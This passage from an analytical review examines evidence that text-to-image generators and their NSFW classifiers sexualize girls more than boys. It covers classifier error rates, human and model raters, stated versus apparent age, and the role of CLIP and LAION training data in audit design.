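| Five-category network | COCO photos | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| CLIP-based network | Web photos | 18.5% | 0.7% | 17.9 |
| CLIP-based network | COCO photos | 5.1% | 0.8% | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Web photos | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | COCO photos | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0 |
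| NudeNet | Nude artworks | 8.3% | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | Nude artworks | 35.0% | 35.7% | −0.7 |
| Private Detector | Nude artworks | 7.7% | 4.5% | 3.2 |

In most rows the error rate is higher for women, so the worry about biased classifiers is well founded. But even the largest gap is about half of the 37 points needed to explain the whole asymmetry, and it comes from a classifier that Wolfe and colleagues didn't use. If theirs had been just as biased, with a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, the true rates would be about 38% for girls and 11% for boys, and the 33-point gap would shrink to about 28.

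The five-category network's 1.2% and 0.2% are too low to use as false-positive rates for the 2023 audit, because Leu and colleagues counted only pictures with a pornographic score above 0.7, while Wolfe and colleagues also counted the "sexy" category, which is far easier to trigger. Getting the right figures would mean running the same photographs through the version of the program used in the audit and counting the same three categories as the audit. This test requires no generated pictures, but no one appears to have published it.

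A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on the images it is tested on. The CLIP-based network's rate for women was more than three times as high on web photographs as on COCO, and it made only one mistake on 11,685 photographs without people. Leu and colleagues covered parts of the pictures to see which parts affected its score, and found that it relied mainly on faces, especially women's. They also noticed that many of the men the classifiers wrongly flagged had features people associate with femininity. This suggests that a classifier can learn to treat looking female as evidence of sexual content, which is the bias that would matter most for the girl and boy prompts.

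Even so, some of the measured gap may come from the photographs. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined the two sets of gender labels that Leu and colleagues had used. A program given only a list of the objects in a photograph predicted the person's gender correctly 76% of the time for COCO and 81% for the web photographs, where chance would give 50%. With the person blacked out and only the background visible, accuracy was 61% and 66%. Women and men thus appear in different surroundings in these collections, and a classifier may be reacting to those surroundings. This makes no difference when correcting a flag rate, since a false alarm counts the same whatever caused it, but it is another reason not to apply an error rate from one set of pictures to another.

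On the web photographs, both classifiers wrongly flagged younger people more often. The five-category network wrongly flagged 1.07% of pictures of children up to 14, 0.91% of those of people aged 15 to 29, and 0.37% of those of adults from 30 to 64. For Stable Diffusion's filter, the rates were 9.1%, 6.8% and 4.0%. Leu and colleagues could not explain why the rates for children were so high. They report age and gender separately, so their results don't show whether the gender gap is wider among the young. Their annotations include both, and a table of error rates for girls and boys would fill one of the most important gaps in the evidence on the 2023 audit.

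Stable Diffusion's built-in filter probably replaced some harmless pictures with black squares in that audit. Another research group, which developed a method for suppressing inappropriate pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4, considered the filter suitable for warning users but did not use it for its measurements because of the high false-positive rate. But the filter's errors were only 1.4 points more common for women on one collection and about equal on the other, so they are unlikely to have added much to the asymmetry.

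These audits provide much less evidence about misses. Leu and colleagues chose not to measure them because they lacked a reliable collection of sexual images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Riccio and colleagues ran their classifiers on 3,043 pornographic pictures and found that they flagged 95.8%, 94.7% and 72.2%, so the 80% in the worked example seems reasonable. However, pornography is easier to detect than merely suggestive pictures. Sensitivity to the latter is probably lower, as the labeled VQGAN-CLIP pictures indicate. Neither audit reports sensitivity by gender.

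Commercial moderation services may have similar biases. An investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website tested programs of the kind social networks seem to use and found that they rated pictures of women as more "racy" than pictures of men. A "racy" score is closer to the "sexy" category than a pornography score is, so this finding may be more relevant to the 2023 audit than the low error rates for pornography.

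Some flags may also reflect bare skin rather than sexualization. Doh and colleagues noticed that, in portraits from both Stable Diffusion versions they used, the women showed more skin around the neck and shoulders, whatever adjective the prompt contained. A classifier that responds to bare skin would pick up this difference in the images.

### People and vision-language models as judges

Human ratings avoid some of these problems. In *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), a study of how to suppress risky content in image generators, three adults rated each picture's sexual explicitness from 1 to 5, with 2 for mildly suggestive pictures without nudity and 5 for explicit ones. An audit using such a scale could report how many pictures fell at each level, which the 2023 audit's combined rate does not show.

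The three raters' reliability was .888, measured with an intraclass correlation, a relative of alpha that also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. But half of the 200 prompts were sexual and half were harmless captions from COCO, so the raters mostly had to tell two very different groups apart. The figure is also for the average of the three raters' scores, which is more reliable than a single rater's, for which the equivalent is about .73. For prompts that name a girl or boy and ask for nothing sexual, most of the disputed pictures would probably be near the lower end of the scale, where agreement is hardest.

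*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* raises the possibility that negatively worded prompts lead to more sexualized pictures, since people rated the results as less suitable for work. But some participants may have marked pictures as unsuitable because they were disturbing or ugly. Asking directly about sexualization would avoid this ambiguity.

Researchers increasingly classify images with vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. These models can apply a detailed definition, while older classifiers have only fixed categories. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) tested InternVL2-76B on pictures that broke a specific rule and on borderline pictures that didn't. For the rules about sexual content, the model was right between 91% and 99% of the time.

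The model's accuracy varied greatly with how the researchers phrased a rule. When a rule about posture depended on whether the pose was "suggestive", the model applied it correctly to 74% of the pictures, and accuracy rose to 98% when the researchers replaced that word with a measurable angle. This is a clear improvement for content moderation, but it has a drawback for an audit of sexualization, because the new rule no longer tests whether the picture presents someone sexually. A picture of a gymnast could break the rule while a plainly suggestive picture complied with it. Much of what the American Psychological Association's definition covers, such as imposing sexuality on someone inappropriately, has no measurable equivalent.

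Combining several models reduces errors only if the models make different mistakes. *ProGuard* labeled the pictures for its training data by majority vote among three vision-language models. If each model mislabeled 10% of pictures independently of the others, the majority vote would mislabel 2.8%. But if all three had learned from similar web data to rate girls as more sexual than boys, they would tend to make the same errors, and the vote would preserve the bias.

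Vision-language models can also be sensitive to details that should not matter. Hirota and colleagues asked several of them gender-neutral questions about people in photographs, such as whether a person could work independently, and measured how much more often they answered yes for men than for women. Slightly blurring the background changed this gap by 166% for one model on the COCO photographs. That percentage looks dramatic because it is relative to a small initial gap, and none of the questions concerned sexual content. Still, an auditor who uses such a model should test it for gender bias first. The auditor could, for example, show it pairs of ordinary, clothed photographs of adults that differ only in the face, as in the face-editing study of vision-language models, and count how often its answer changes with the apparent gender.

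## Stated age, apparent age and comparison with adults

The 2023 audit reports NSFW flag rates by stated age, the age written in the prompt. A flag doesn't show how old the person in a picture looks, so treating these rates as findings about pictures of children assumes that the generators drew people of roughly the stated age. Wolfe and colleagues couldn't check this because they had decided not to look at any picture whose prompt stated an age below 18.

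Apparent age is how old the person in a picture looks to viewers. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, by Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University, provides the best evidence on how apparent age relates to stated age in generated pictures of girls.

### How old generated girls look

Castleman and Korolova tested four systems: Meta's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. Each prompt named a Black or a white girl and stated an age of 10, 14 or 18. Every prompt also specified clothing and contained one of three descriptive words that the researchers had chosen to bring out sexualization, so the results don't show what a plain prompt would return. Each system made 20 pictures for every combination of race, age and word, or 360 in total.

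The researchers first tried automated scoring, with CLIP and with a language model as judge, but found that neither assessed the pictures faithfully. They then recruited 192 annotators in the United States, half women and half men. A third were Black, a third were white, and the rest were Asian or of another race. Each annotator rated about 45 pictures from one system, and six annotators rated each picture. The annotators estimated the pictured person's age in years and scored how revealing the clothing was on a scale from 1 to 5.

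The paper's appendix gives the average age estimate for each of 24 randomly chosen pictures, one for each combination of system, race and stated age. The figures in this table are calculated from those estimates.

| Stated age | Average estimated age (8 pictures) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 4.3 and 7.7 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 7.8 and 13.3 |
| 18 | 20.3 | 14.7 and 26.2 |

The stated age clearly had an effect, but annotators thought all sixteen girls with a stated age of 10 or 14 looked younger than that. For these two ages, this small sample doesn't support the usual worry that a generator ignores the stated age and draws a grown woman.

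The sample is limited evidence about the 2023 audit. It contains only 24 pictures, and the descriptive word changed along with the stated age, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of stated age. The four systems are also newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN-CLIP, which may have followed stated ages less closely. Testing the older generators would require estimating the ages of the people in their pictures, and no one seems to have published such a test.

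Age estimates varied most at a stated age of 18. In one set of pictures with that stated age, the average estimate was only 15.9. An auditor who restricts a study to a stated age of 18 may therefore still get pictures of people who look like minors, which matters because some legal definitions depend on apparent age. Eighteen is also a poor choice as the only adult age in an audit, because the rate for that age may combine pictures of people who look 15 with pictures of women who look 26.

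### Differences between Black and white girls

Castleman and Korolova designed their study to test for adultification. They cite psychological research from 2014 that found people overestimated Black children's ages more often than white children's and were less likely to see Black children as innocent. Other research they cite links such perceptions to school suspensions and unnecessary tests for sexually transmitted infections.

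The table lists the average for Black girls minus the average for white girls. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

| System | Age gap at 10, 14 and 18 (years) | Clothing gap at 10, 14 and 18 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.4, 1.2\*, 2.2\* | 0.27\*, 0.20, 0.21 |
| Playground | 0.2, 0.8, 3.5\* | 0.51\*, 0.71\*, 0.77\* |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −1.2\*, −0.5, 2.5\* | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 |
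| FLUX | −0.4, −2.7, −0.5 | 0.17, −0.16, 0.07 |

In pictures from Meta's system, annotators judged Black girls to be up to 2.2 years older than white girls and rated their clothing up to 0.27 points more revealing. For Playground, the largest gaps were 3.5 years and 0.77 points. A gap of 0.77 points is equivalent to about three in four ratings moving up one step on the scale. Annotators found no consistent difference for Stable Diffusion or FLUX. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, Black girls looked younger than white girls at a stated age of 10 and older at 18.

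The "up to" figures for Meta come from different stated ages, 18 for the age gap and 10 for the clothing gap, and at each of these ages the other gap is not significant. The summary "older and in more revealing clothing" is true of Meta's pictures overall, but the study doesn't firmly establish both differences for girls of any one stated age, as it does for Playground at 18.

Apparent age can't fully explain why Black girls' clothing was more revealing. If it did, the clothing gap should have been small wherever the age gap was small. At a stated age of 10, however, Playground's clothing gap was half a point, although its age gap was only 0.2 years. At 18, Stable Diffusion had an age gap of 2.5 years and almost no clothing gap. Researchers therefore need to measure both apparent age and how revealing the clothing is.

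A gap near zero means only that the two groups had similar averages, and both averages could still be high. Castleman and Korolova raise the possibility that some systems narrow the gap by sexualizing both groups more, which critics of fairness methods call "leveling down".

#### Bias among the annotators

If people tend to see Black girls as older, the annotators may have done so too, and the measured gaps would partly reflect the annotators' perceptions rather than the generators. The researchers acknowledge this. Agreement among annotators was fairly high (Krippendorff's alpha between .705 and .723, where 1 is perfect agreement), but high agreement does not rule out a bias that the annotators share.

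Comparing the systems gives better evidence about whether annotator bias explains the age gaps. The researchers recruited all the annotators in the same way over three days, so a tendency to see Black girls as older should have affected every system's pictures. But at a stated age of 10, annotators judged Stable Diffusion's Black girls to be 1.2 years younger than its white girls. A constant bias of about a year could have inflated every age gap in the table, but it couldn't have caused the differences between systems. The comparison can't rule out a bias that varies with the style or realism of the pictures.

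The tests may somewhat overstate statistical significance. Each average covers 360 ratings of 60 pictures, and six ratings of one picture provide less information than ratings of six different pictures. A test that treats all 360 ratings as independent will produce p-values that are too small. The paper describes its test only as a one-sample t-test for a difference in means, so it is unclear whether it treated ratings or pictures as the observations. This matters little for Playground's clothing gaps, which are large and present at all three ages, but it matters more for the borderline results.

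#### Missing comparison groups

The image study left out Asian and Latina girls because of the cost of annotation, so its results could reflect a general difference between white girls and all other girls.

Castleman and Korolova also tested seven language models, this time including these groups. They asked the models to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits linked to adultification, such as defiance and maturity, and on neutral or pleasant traits, such as kindness. Six of the seven rated Black girls higher than white girls on the adultification traits, and the average gap across the models was 0.62 points. But the models also rated Black girls 0.43 points higher on the pleasant traits, so only the remaining 0.19 points is specific to adultification. For Asian girls, the gap with white girls was smaller on the adultification traits (0.12 points) than on the pleasant ones (0.21).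 This suggests that the language models' bias did not simply separate white girls from all others, but image generators are different models and may not share the pattern.

Because the study included no boys, it also can't show whether the generators made Black boys look older than white boys. Research on Black children in general gives reason to expect that they would.

The results are still relevant to that audit, whose prompts stated an age and gender but no race. A flag rate for "girl" is an average over the girls a generator depicts. If nearly all of them are white, the rate is weak evidence about pictures of Black girls, and at least two of these four systems treated the groups differently.

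### Four cells instead of two

Comparing girls with boys can't show whether a generator sexualizes female people of all ages equally or girls in particular, because either would produce a higher flag rate for "girl" than for "boy". To tell the two apart, an auditor also needs the rates for "woman" and "man".

The following example uses children's rates from the 2023 audit (the highest for girls on Stable Diffusion and the highest for boys on either generator) and invented rates for adults.

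| | Female | Male | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | girl: 42% | boy: 9% | 33 points |
| Adult | woman: 25% | man: 8% | 17 points |
| Age gap | 17 points | 1 point | 16 points |

The gender gap is 33 points among children and 17 among adults. The difference between the two gaps is the part due to the combination of being young and being female:

(42 − 9) − (25 − 8) = 33 − 17 = 16 points

Statisticians call this an interaction. Starting with the age gaps gives the same answer, since (42 − 25) − (9 − 8) is also 16. In this example, about half of the gap between girls and boys also exists between women and men, and the other half is specific to children.

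The girl and boy rates alone can't reveal which situation applies. With the same 42% and 9%, and with the rate for "man" fixed at 8%, the interaction depends entirely on the rate for "woman":

| Invented rate for "woman" | Gender gap among adults | Due to the combination | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 points | 16 points | The gender gap is wider for children |
| 41% | 33 points | 0 points | The gap is the same at both ages |
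| 60% | 52 points | −19 points | The gender gap is wider for adults |

The 42% would be unacceptable under any of these outcomes, but they call for different explanations. An interaction of zero would suggest a general bias against women that extends to girls, while a large positive interaction would require an explanation involving childhood or adolescence.

#### Scale, sample size and classifier errors

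Whether gender and age interact can depend on whether rates are compared as differences or as ratios. Suppose the rates for "woman" and "man" were 28% and 6%. Flagged pictures would then be 4.7 times as common for females as for males at both ages, so there would be no interaction in the ratios. But the gap between females and males would be 33 points for children and 22 for adults, an interaction of 11 points. Both comparisons are valid, but differences are more useful for counting how many additional sexualized pictures users would see, and ratios for asking whether the same relative bias applies at both ages.

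An interaction also requires many more pictures than a simple gap, because the random errors of four rates add up. The standard error of the 16 points is:

√((0.42 × 0.58 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n)

Here n is the number of pictures per cell. With 100 pictures per cell, as in the 2023 audit, the standard error is 7.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 31 points. The auditor could conclude that the combination had some effect but could say very little about its size. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take about 900 pictures per cell.

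The four-cell design can cancel out some classifier bias. If the classifier's errors added 5 points to the rates for both "girl" and "woman", each gender gap would be 5 points too large, and the excess would disappear when one gap is subtracted from the other. This works only if the errors are the same for children and adults. In Leu and colleagues' tests on web photographs, two classifiers raised more false alarms for children than for adults over 30, which suggests the errors may differ.

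#### Sorting pictures by apparent age

Stated and apparent age differ, but sorting the finished pictures by how old the people look before calculating the rates creates a new problem, because clothing, make-up and pose affect both how old someone looks and whether a picture looks sexualized.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures from prompts that state an age of 15, and annotators mark 40 as sexualized. The people look adult in 30 of those 40 and in 10 of the other 60. The rate of sexualization is then 17% (10 of 60) among pictures of people who look like minors and 75% (30 of 40) among pictures of people who look adult. An auditor who kept only the young-looking pictures would report 17% and omit the cases of adultification, in which the generator responded to a request for a 15-year-old by making her look older and more sexual.

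The rate by stated age measures how often prompts naming a given age produce sexualized images. The rate by apparent age measures how often images that viewers would judge to show someone of a given age are sexualized. Both are worth reporting, but only the rate by stated age gives a controlled comparison, because the auditor sets the stated age and the generator determines the apparent age.

Annotators and classifiers can also judge gender only by appearance. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that labels based on perceived gender can give valid measurements of discrimination against women, because that discrimination often depends on how others perceive a person. They also argue that such labels can't capture discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, and that assigning the labels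 is itself harmful. By the same reasoning, a four-cell audit could measure how a generator depicts girls and women, but it would leave out nonbinary people.

### Which cells have audits filled?

Wolfe and colleagues covered the categories "girl" and "boy". Castleman and Korolova covered only "girl", which they divided by race. Doh and colleagues, who generated portraits with two later versions of Stable Diffusion, covered "woman" and "man". None of these audits covers all four categories.

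A published audit with all four cells may exist, but it would be unusual. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed research on bias in image generators and found that automated audits that combine two or more personal characteristics usually cover only gender and race. Some benchmarks include age, but they mostly concern which groups appear in pictures and in what roles.

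The 2023 audit provides the closest thing to a four-cell comparison, if its images for age 18 are treated as the adult cells. For VQGAN-CLIP, the gender gap was between 64 and 73 percentage points at 17, depending on the unpublished rate for boys, and 44 points at 18. The interaction is therefore between 20 and 29 points, with a margin of error of about 14. For Stable Diffusion, the girls' rate was 42% at both 14 and 18, so the interaction can't be more than 9 points in either direction before allowing for chance. The results thus differ between the two generators. This is a very rough substitute for a comparison with adults, since the prompts for 18 still used "girl" and "boy", and one year of age is a small step from childhood to adulthood.

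Rates from another audit can't fill the empty cells, because a difference between the 2023 rate for girls and a later study's rate for women could come from the model version, the prompt wording, the classifier or its threshold, as well as from age.

The missing cells matter most for claims that compare girls with adult men, such as "image generators sexualize girls far more than men". In the invented example that gap is 42 − 8 = 34 points, and it combines three effects:

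- 17 points for being female, as measured among adults
- 1 point for being young, as measured among males
- 16 points for the combination

Such a claim may accurately describe the two rates, but it can't support a conclusion about children, because much of the gap might remain if "girl" were replaced with "woman". It can't support a conclusion about gender alone either. Comparing girls with boys only partly avoids the first problem. A comparison between girls and women would show whether youth makes matters worse, but none of these studies makes it.

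### Women of different nationalities

Prompts about adults raise fewer ethical problems, so researchers have studied them in more detail. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate front-facing photos of people from six continents and 27 countries. They wrote 136 prompts with no sexual wording, each naming a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender, and generated 50 images per prompt.

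The study was originally about whom the model draws when a prompt says only "a person". The researchers turned to sexualization when they noticed that Stable Diffusion's output filter was replacing some pictures of women with black squares, an average of 7 to 10 out of 50 for certain countries. They then ran NSFW Detector, the program from the 2023 audit, on all the pictures. This table gives the average score in the detector's "sexy" category.

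| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |
| All prompts naming a woman | 0.26 |
| All prompts naming a nonbinary person | 0.10 |
| All prompts naming a man | 0.04 |

The gap between women and men is in the same direction as the gap between girls and boys in the 2023 audit. But Venezuelan and Japanese women differ by 0.64, much more than the 0.22 between women and men overall. A single rate for "woman" would therefore depend heavily on which women the generator drew, and an auditor filling the adult cells of a four-cell design would need to decide whether to state a nationality. No comparable figures exist for girls of different nationalities.

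These scores aren't flag rates, although Ghosh and Caliskan sometimes call them probabilities of an NSFW result. An average of 0.26 could come from 50 pictures that each scored 0.26, and the detector would flag none of them if their "neutral" scores were higher. It could also come from 13 pictures that scored 1 and 37 that scored 0, which would give a flag rate of 26%. This is another reason not to compare 0.26 and 0.04 with the 2023 rates of 42% and 9%.

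Some of the published averages are also inconsistent. The detector's five scores for a picture add up to one, so the averages for "sexy" and "neutral" shouldn't add up to more than one. For Colombian women they add up to 1.24, and for eight of the eleven nationalities in the published results the excess is too large to come from rounding. The score for British women is 0.16 in one place and 0.11 in another. The researchers may have averaged the categories over different sets of pictures. The exact values therefore deserve little weight, but averaging is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.77 and 0.16, and the researchers also examined the pictures by eye.

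The filter had only a limited effect on the scores. It withheld 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. Even if all 17 had received the maximum score, the average for the three countries would have risen by at most about 0.11.

A more serious objection is that the detector may be biased by nationality. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that it tends to miss sexualized pictures, as Wolfe and colleagues found, so their scores are probably too low. But Wolfe and colleagues didn't compare nationalities. A detector can miss many sexualized pictures overall and still score harmless pictures of some groups higher than those of others. Human ratings of a few hundred pictures, broken down by country, would show whether the ranking is accurate.

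### Human ratings of women, men and nonbinary people

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* provides human ratings, along with estimates of apparent age. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University wrote 1,496 prompts that described a man, a woman or a nonbinary person in positive, negative or neutral terms, such as hair color or nose shape. They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and to F-Lite, which its developers say they trained only on safe-for-work pictures. For each prompt, each model made one picture from the prompt and one from a longer description written by a language model, for a total of 5,984 pictures.

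Sixty people rated 1,200 of these pictures, split equally by gender and by tone of prompt. All raters were women or nonbinary people aged 20 to 35 who lived in the UK and used visual social media such as Instagram. Three raters scored each picture from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work) according to whether it contained nudity or was sexualized, and placed the person shown in one of seven age ranges.

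#### Ratings by gender

The raters gave 56% of the pictures the lowest score and 78% a score in the lower half of the scale. The paper's abstract describes the remaining 22% as "explicit content", which is too strong, since a score of 4 on this scale could mean a mildly suggestive picture. The question also combined nudity and sexualization, so the ratings can't separate them. The raters agreed moderately on this question (Krippendorff's alpha = .568).

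The differences between women and men that the paper highlights confound gender with the tone of the prompt. The relevant comparison for an audit of gender is between women and men under neutral prompts. Those two groups differed by only 0.045 points on the six-point scale, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The study therefore found no gender gap, rather than a reversed gap, for adults when the prompt was neutral. If the ratings are spread evenly, each group has about 400, and the 95% margin of error is roughly a quarter of a point. The study could have missed a small gap, but probably not a large one.

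This is hard to reconcile with the results of Doh and colleagues, who used a smaller version of the same Stable Diffusion release and found that a classifier flagged women more often than men. The classifier may be biased against women in a way the human raters were not. The prompts may also explain the difference, since one study asked for a front photo and the other for a full-length picture of someone with a particular physical feature. The raters also saw the prompt next to each picture, which may have affected their judgments. The simplest test would be to have people rate Doh and colleagues' pictures and run the classifier on these 1,200.

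The paper's other gender differences are harder to interpret. The paper reports the differences between pairs of groups but not the groups' averages, and it doesn't state which group it subtracted from which. Readers therefore have to rely on the researchers' description for the direction of each difference.

#### Apparent ages of pictures meant to show adults

None of the prompts asked for a child, although some contained words such as "youthful". The raters placed 74% of the people in the two ranges from 18 to 34, and 2.4% under 18. If all 1,200 pictures received three ratings, that is about 86 ratings. These could come from as few as 29 pictures, if all three raters agreed, or as many as 86, if only one rater placed each picture under 18. The share of pictures that at least one rater took for a minor is therefore between 2.4% and about 7%.

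Even words for adults, then, don't completely fix the apparent age. The share is small, however, and would probably have little effect on a rate for "woman" or "man". It may matter more that most of the adults looked young. Comparing girls with women who mostly look 18 to 34 would show little about how the generators depict women of 50. A prompt that stated an adult age, such as 40, would make the contrast with a teenager clearer.

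The researchers report that nonbinary people in images generated from negative prompts looked younger than women in images generated from prompts of any tone. The difference was a third to a half of an age range, or very roughly three to five years. They also received higher NSFW scores than women generated from neutral prompts. The researchers call this combination of youth and sexualization troubling.

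These are group averages, so they don't establish that the same pictures were both younger-looking and more sexualized. The averages would have been the same if half of the pictures had looked young and harmless and the other half older and sexualized. The raters answered both questions about every picture, so the researchers could compare the answers directly, without generating new pictures. That comparison would show, for adults at least, whether sexualized pictures tend to look younger or older than others from the same prompts.

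## How training data and text encoders could produce the asymmetry

The usual explanation for the asymmetry is that image generators learn it from the web, where people sexualize girls and women more often than boys and men. This is plausible, and there is good evidence that training data shapes related biases. It is much less clear which part of a generator learns to associate "girl" with sexualized content, or whether changing the data would remove the association.

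### How a plain word picks up a sexual association

The word "girl" has no sexual meaning, but it could acquire a sexual visual association in four steps.

1. A program collects images from web pages along with their alt text, a short description meant for people who can't see the image. Some sites fill the alt text with popular search terms instead.
2. CLIP learns from these pairs which images and captions go together. If many sexualized images have "girl" in their captions, CLIP makes fewer errors by scoring the word highly with such images.
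3. The generator learns what kind of picture to draw for each encoded caption. If captions with "girl" often came with sexualized images, its best guess for such a caption includes them.
4. A user enters a plain prompt that names a girl. The prompt leaves clothing, pose and setting open, so the generator fills them in with what usually accompanied those words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the training images captioned "girl" are sexualized, compared with 4% of those captioned "boy". A generator that matched the proportions in its training data would produce sexualized images at the same rates. Stable Diffusion can exceed the rates in its data because it uses guidance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with a given caption from images in general.

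Captions can associate "girl" with sexual terms even when the picture is harmless. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of web data, found many ordinary images whose alt text contained sexual terms. A text encoder trained on captions that often pair "girl" with such terms may encode the words similarly.

### The encoder and the generator's own images

Stable Diffusion 1.4 could have learned the association from two sets of training data. OpenAI trained the text encoder on its own private collection of images and captions. Stable Diffusion's developers left this encoder unchanged and trained the rest of the generator on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs.

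The asymmetry can arise even if the text encoder has no sexual associations. As long as the encoder gives "girl" and "boy" different encodings, the generator can learn from its own training images what to draw for each. A biased encoder can also skew the pictures when the generator's training images are balanced. If the encoding of "girl" is close to those of sexual captions, the generator may produce similar images for both. This probably matters most for uncommon prompts. A generator trained on a million captions containing a word can learn what that word usually looks like, but for a rarer combination, such as a gender with an exact age, it has to rely more on similar captions.

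Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, proved a version of this for diffusion models. Take a plain prompt b, such as "nurse", and the same prompt with an attribute a, such as "woman nurse". If e is the encoding, their theorem states:

if ‖e(b) − e(a + b)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T), then TV(b, a + b) ≤ ε

Here L limits how fast the generator's output can change as the encoding changes. T is the length of the denoising process, and it appears because the proof adds up the differences over the whole process. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of pictures. If "nurse" is encoded almost like "woman nurse", the generator must draw mostly women for "nurse". The same reasoning would apply if "girl" were encoded almost like a sexual description.

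The researchers concede that the theorem requires the two encodings to be extremely close. The theorem also holds in only one direction, so a sexualized output doesn't imply a biased encoding.

The effects of the training data and the text encoder are harder to separate because LAION's makers also used CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. For LAION-400M, an earlier collection of about 414 million pairs, they discarded every pair with a CLIP similarity score below 0.3. CLIP's associations may therefore have influenced which images the generator was trained on as well as how it processed the captions.

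### The embedding association test

Wolfe and colleagues measured CLIP's associations with an embedding association test, which checks whether one group of images is closer than another to a given set of texts. It first calculates a score for each image w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all texts a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all texts b in B

A and B are two sets of texts, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A positive s means that the image is closer to A than to B. The test then compares two groups of images, X and Y:

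d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size d is the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With groups of equal size, d can't exceed 2 in this version of the formula.

For the test on professions, X was 20 images of women and Y was 20 images of men, all from Google image searches for scientists, doctors or chief executives. The researchers excluded suggestive images. Set A contained six phrases describing a person in sexual terms, and set B contained six words or phrases for the profession. The researchers put each word or phrase into five sentence formats, which made 30 texts per set.

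A positive d means that CLIP's similarity to the sexual texts minus its similarity to the professional ones is higher, on average, for images of women than for images of men. Both groups can still be closer to the professional texts. Suppose that images of women have an average similarity of 0.18 to the sexual texts and 0.24 to the professional ones, and images of men have 0.15 and 0.25. The average differences are −0.06 and −0.10, and if their standard deviation across images is 0.04, d is 1.0.

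Wolfe and colleagues ran the test on nine CLIP models:

| Profession | Models with a significant effect | Range of d |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 8 of 9 | 0.32 to 1.20 |
| Medicine | 7 of 9 | 0.18 to 1.11 |
| Science | 3 of 9 | −0.07 to 0.65 |

Of the 27 tests, 18 were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance alone. These results are not independent, however, because all nine models were tested on the same photographs and eight were trained on the same OpenAI data.

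The results may also partly reflect the more familiar stereotype that associates professional jobs with men. If CLIP matches images of women less closely than images of men with "chief executive officer", d rises even when both are equally close to the sexual texts. The paper reports only d, so the two effects can't be separated. Replacing the professional texts with neutral ones, such as "person", would show how much of the result comes from the sexual texts.

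### Do the encoders' results match the generators' outputs?

Wolfe and colleagues applied the same formula to test whether CLIP associates emotions less strongly with objectified women. They used standardized photographs of ten women, each shown fully clothed and partially clothed with the same facial expressions. The text sets differed only by an emotion word, as in "angry person" and "person". A positive d means CLIP associates the emotion words more strongly with the fully clothed photographs.

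The table compares the two encoders that the image experiment used. ViT-B/32 guided VQGAN-CLIP, and Stable Diffusion used the text half of ViT-L/14. For the emotions, the two numbers are for strong and subtle expressions. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Test | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.09\*, 1.12\* | 0.26, 0.20 |
| Sadness | 0.95\*, 1.42\* | 0.33, 0.20 |
| Happiness | 0.22, 0.19 | −1.08\*, −0.43 |
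| Science | 0.60\* | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 0.37 | 1.11\* |
| Business | 1.03\* | 0.68\* |

Stable Diffusion returned far more sexualized pictures for girls than for boys, but its encoder showed no significant bias for anger and sadness, and a large effect in the opposite direction for strong happiness. The asymmetry therefore did not require the emotion bias that the paper's first experiment measured. This counts against a simple causal account in which CLIP learns to objectify women and passes this on to the generator, which then sexualizes girls.

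VQGAN-CLIP's higher peak rate fits the account better, because its encoder shows the large emotion effects. But the two generators differ in almost every other respect, so comparing them can't establish a relationship.

The account could still be correct. ViT-L/14 did associate women with sex in business and medicine, and its effect for medicine was the largest of the nine models. The emotion test included no men and no texts with "girl", so it didn't directly measure the association in question. It also used only 40 photographs in each comparison. If they are treated as independent, the 95% interval around ViT-L/14's 0.26 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so a large effect is possible.

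Both tests also compare images with texts, but Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. An association that comes from how CLIP processes photographs can't reach the generator through the text encoder. The tests are much more relevant to VQGAN-CLIP, which directly maximizes the similarity between image and text. A test of Stable Diffusion's encoder should use only text, for example by checking whether "woman" is closer than "man" to a set of sexual phrases, but Wolfe and colleagues did not run one.

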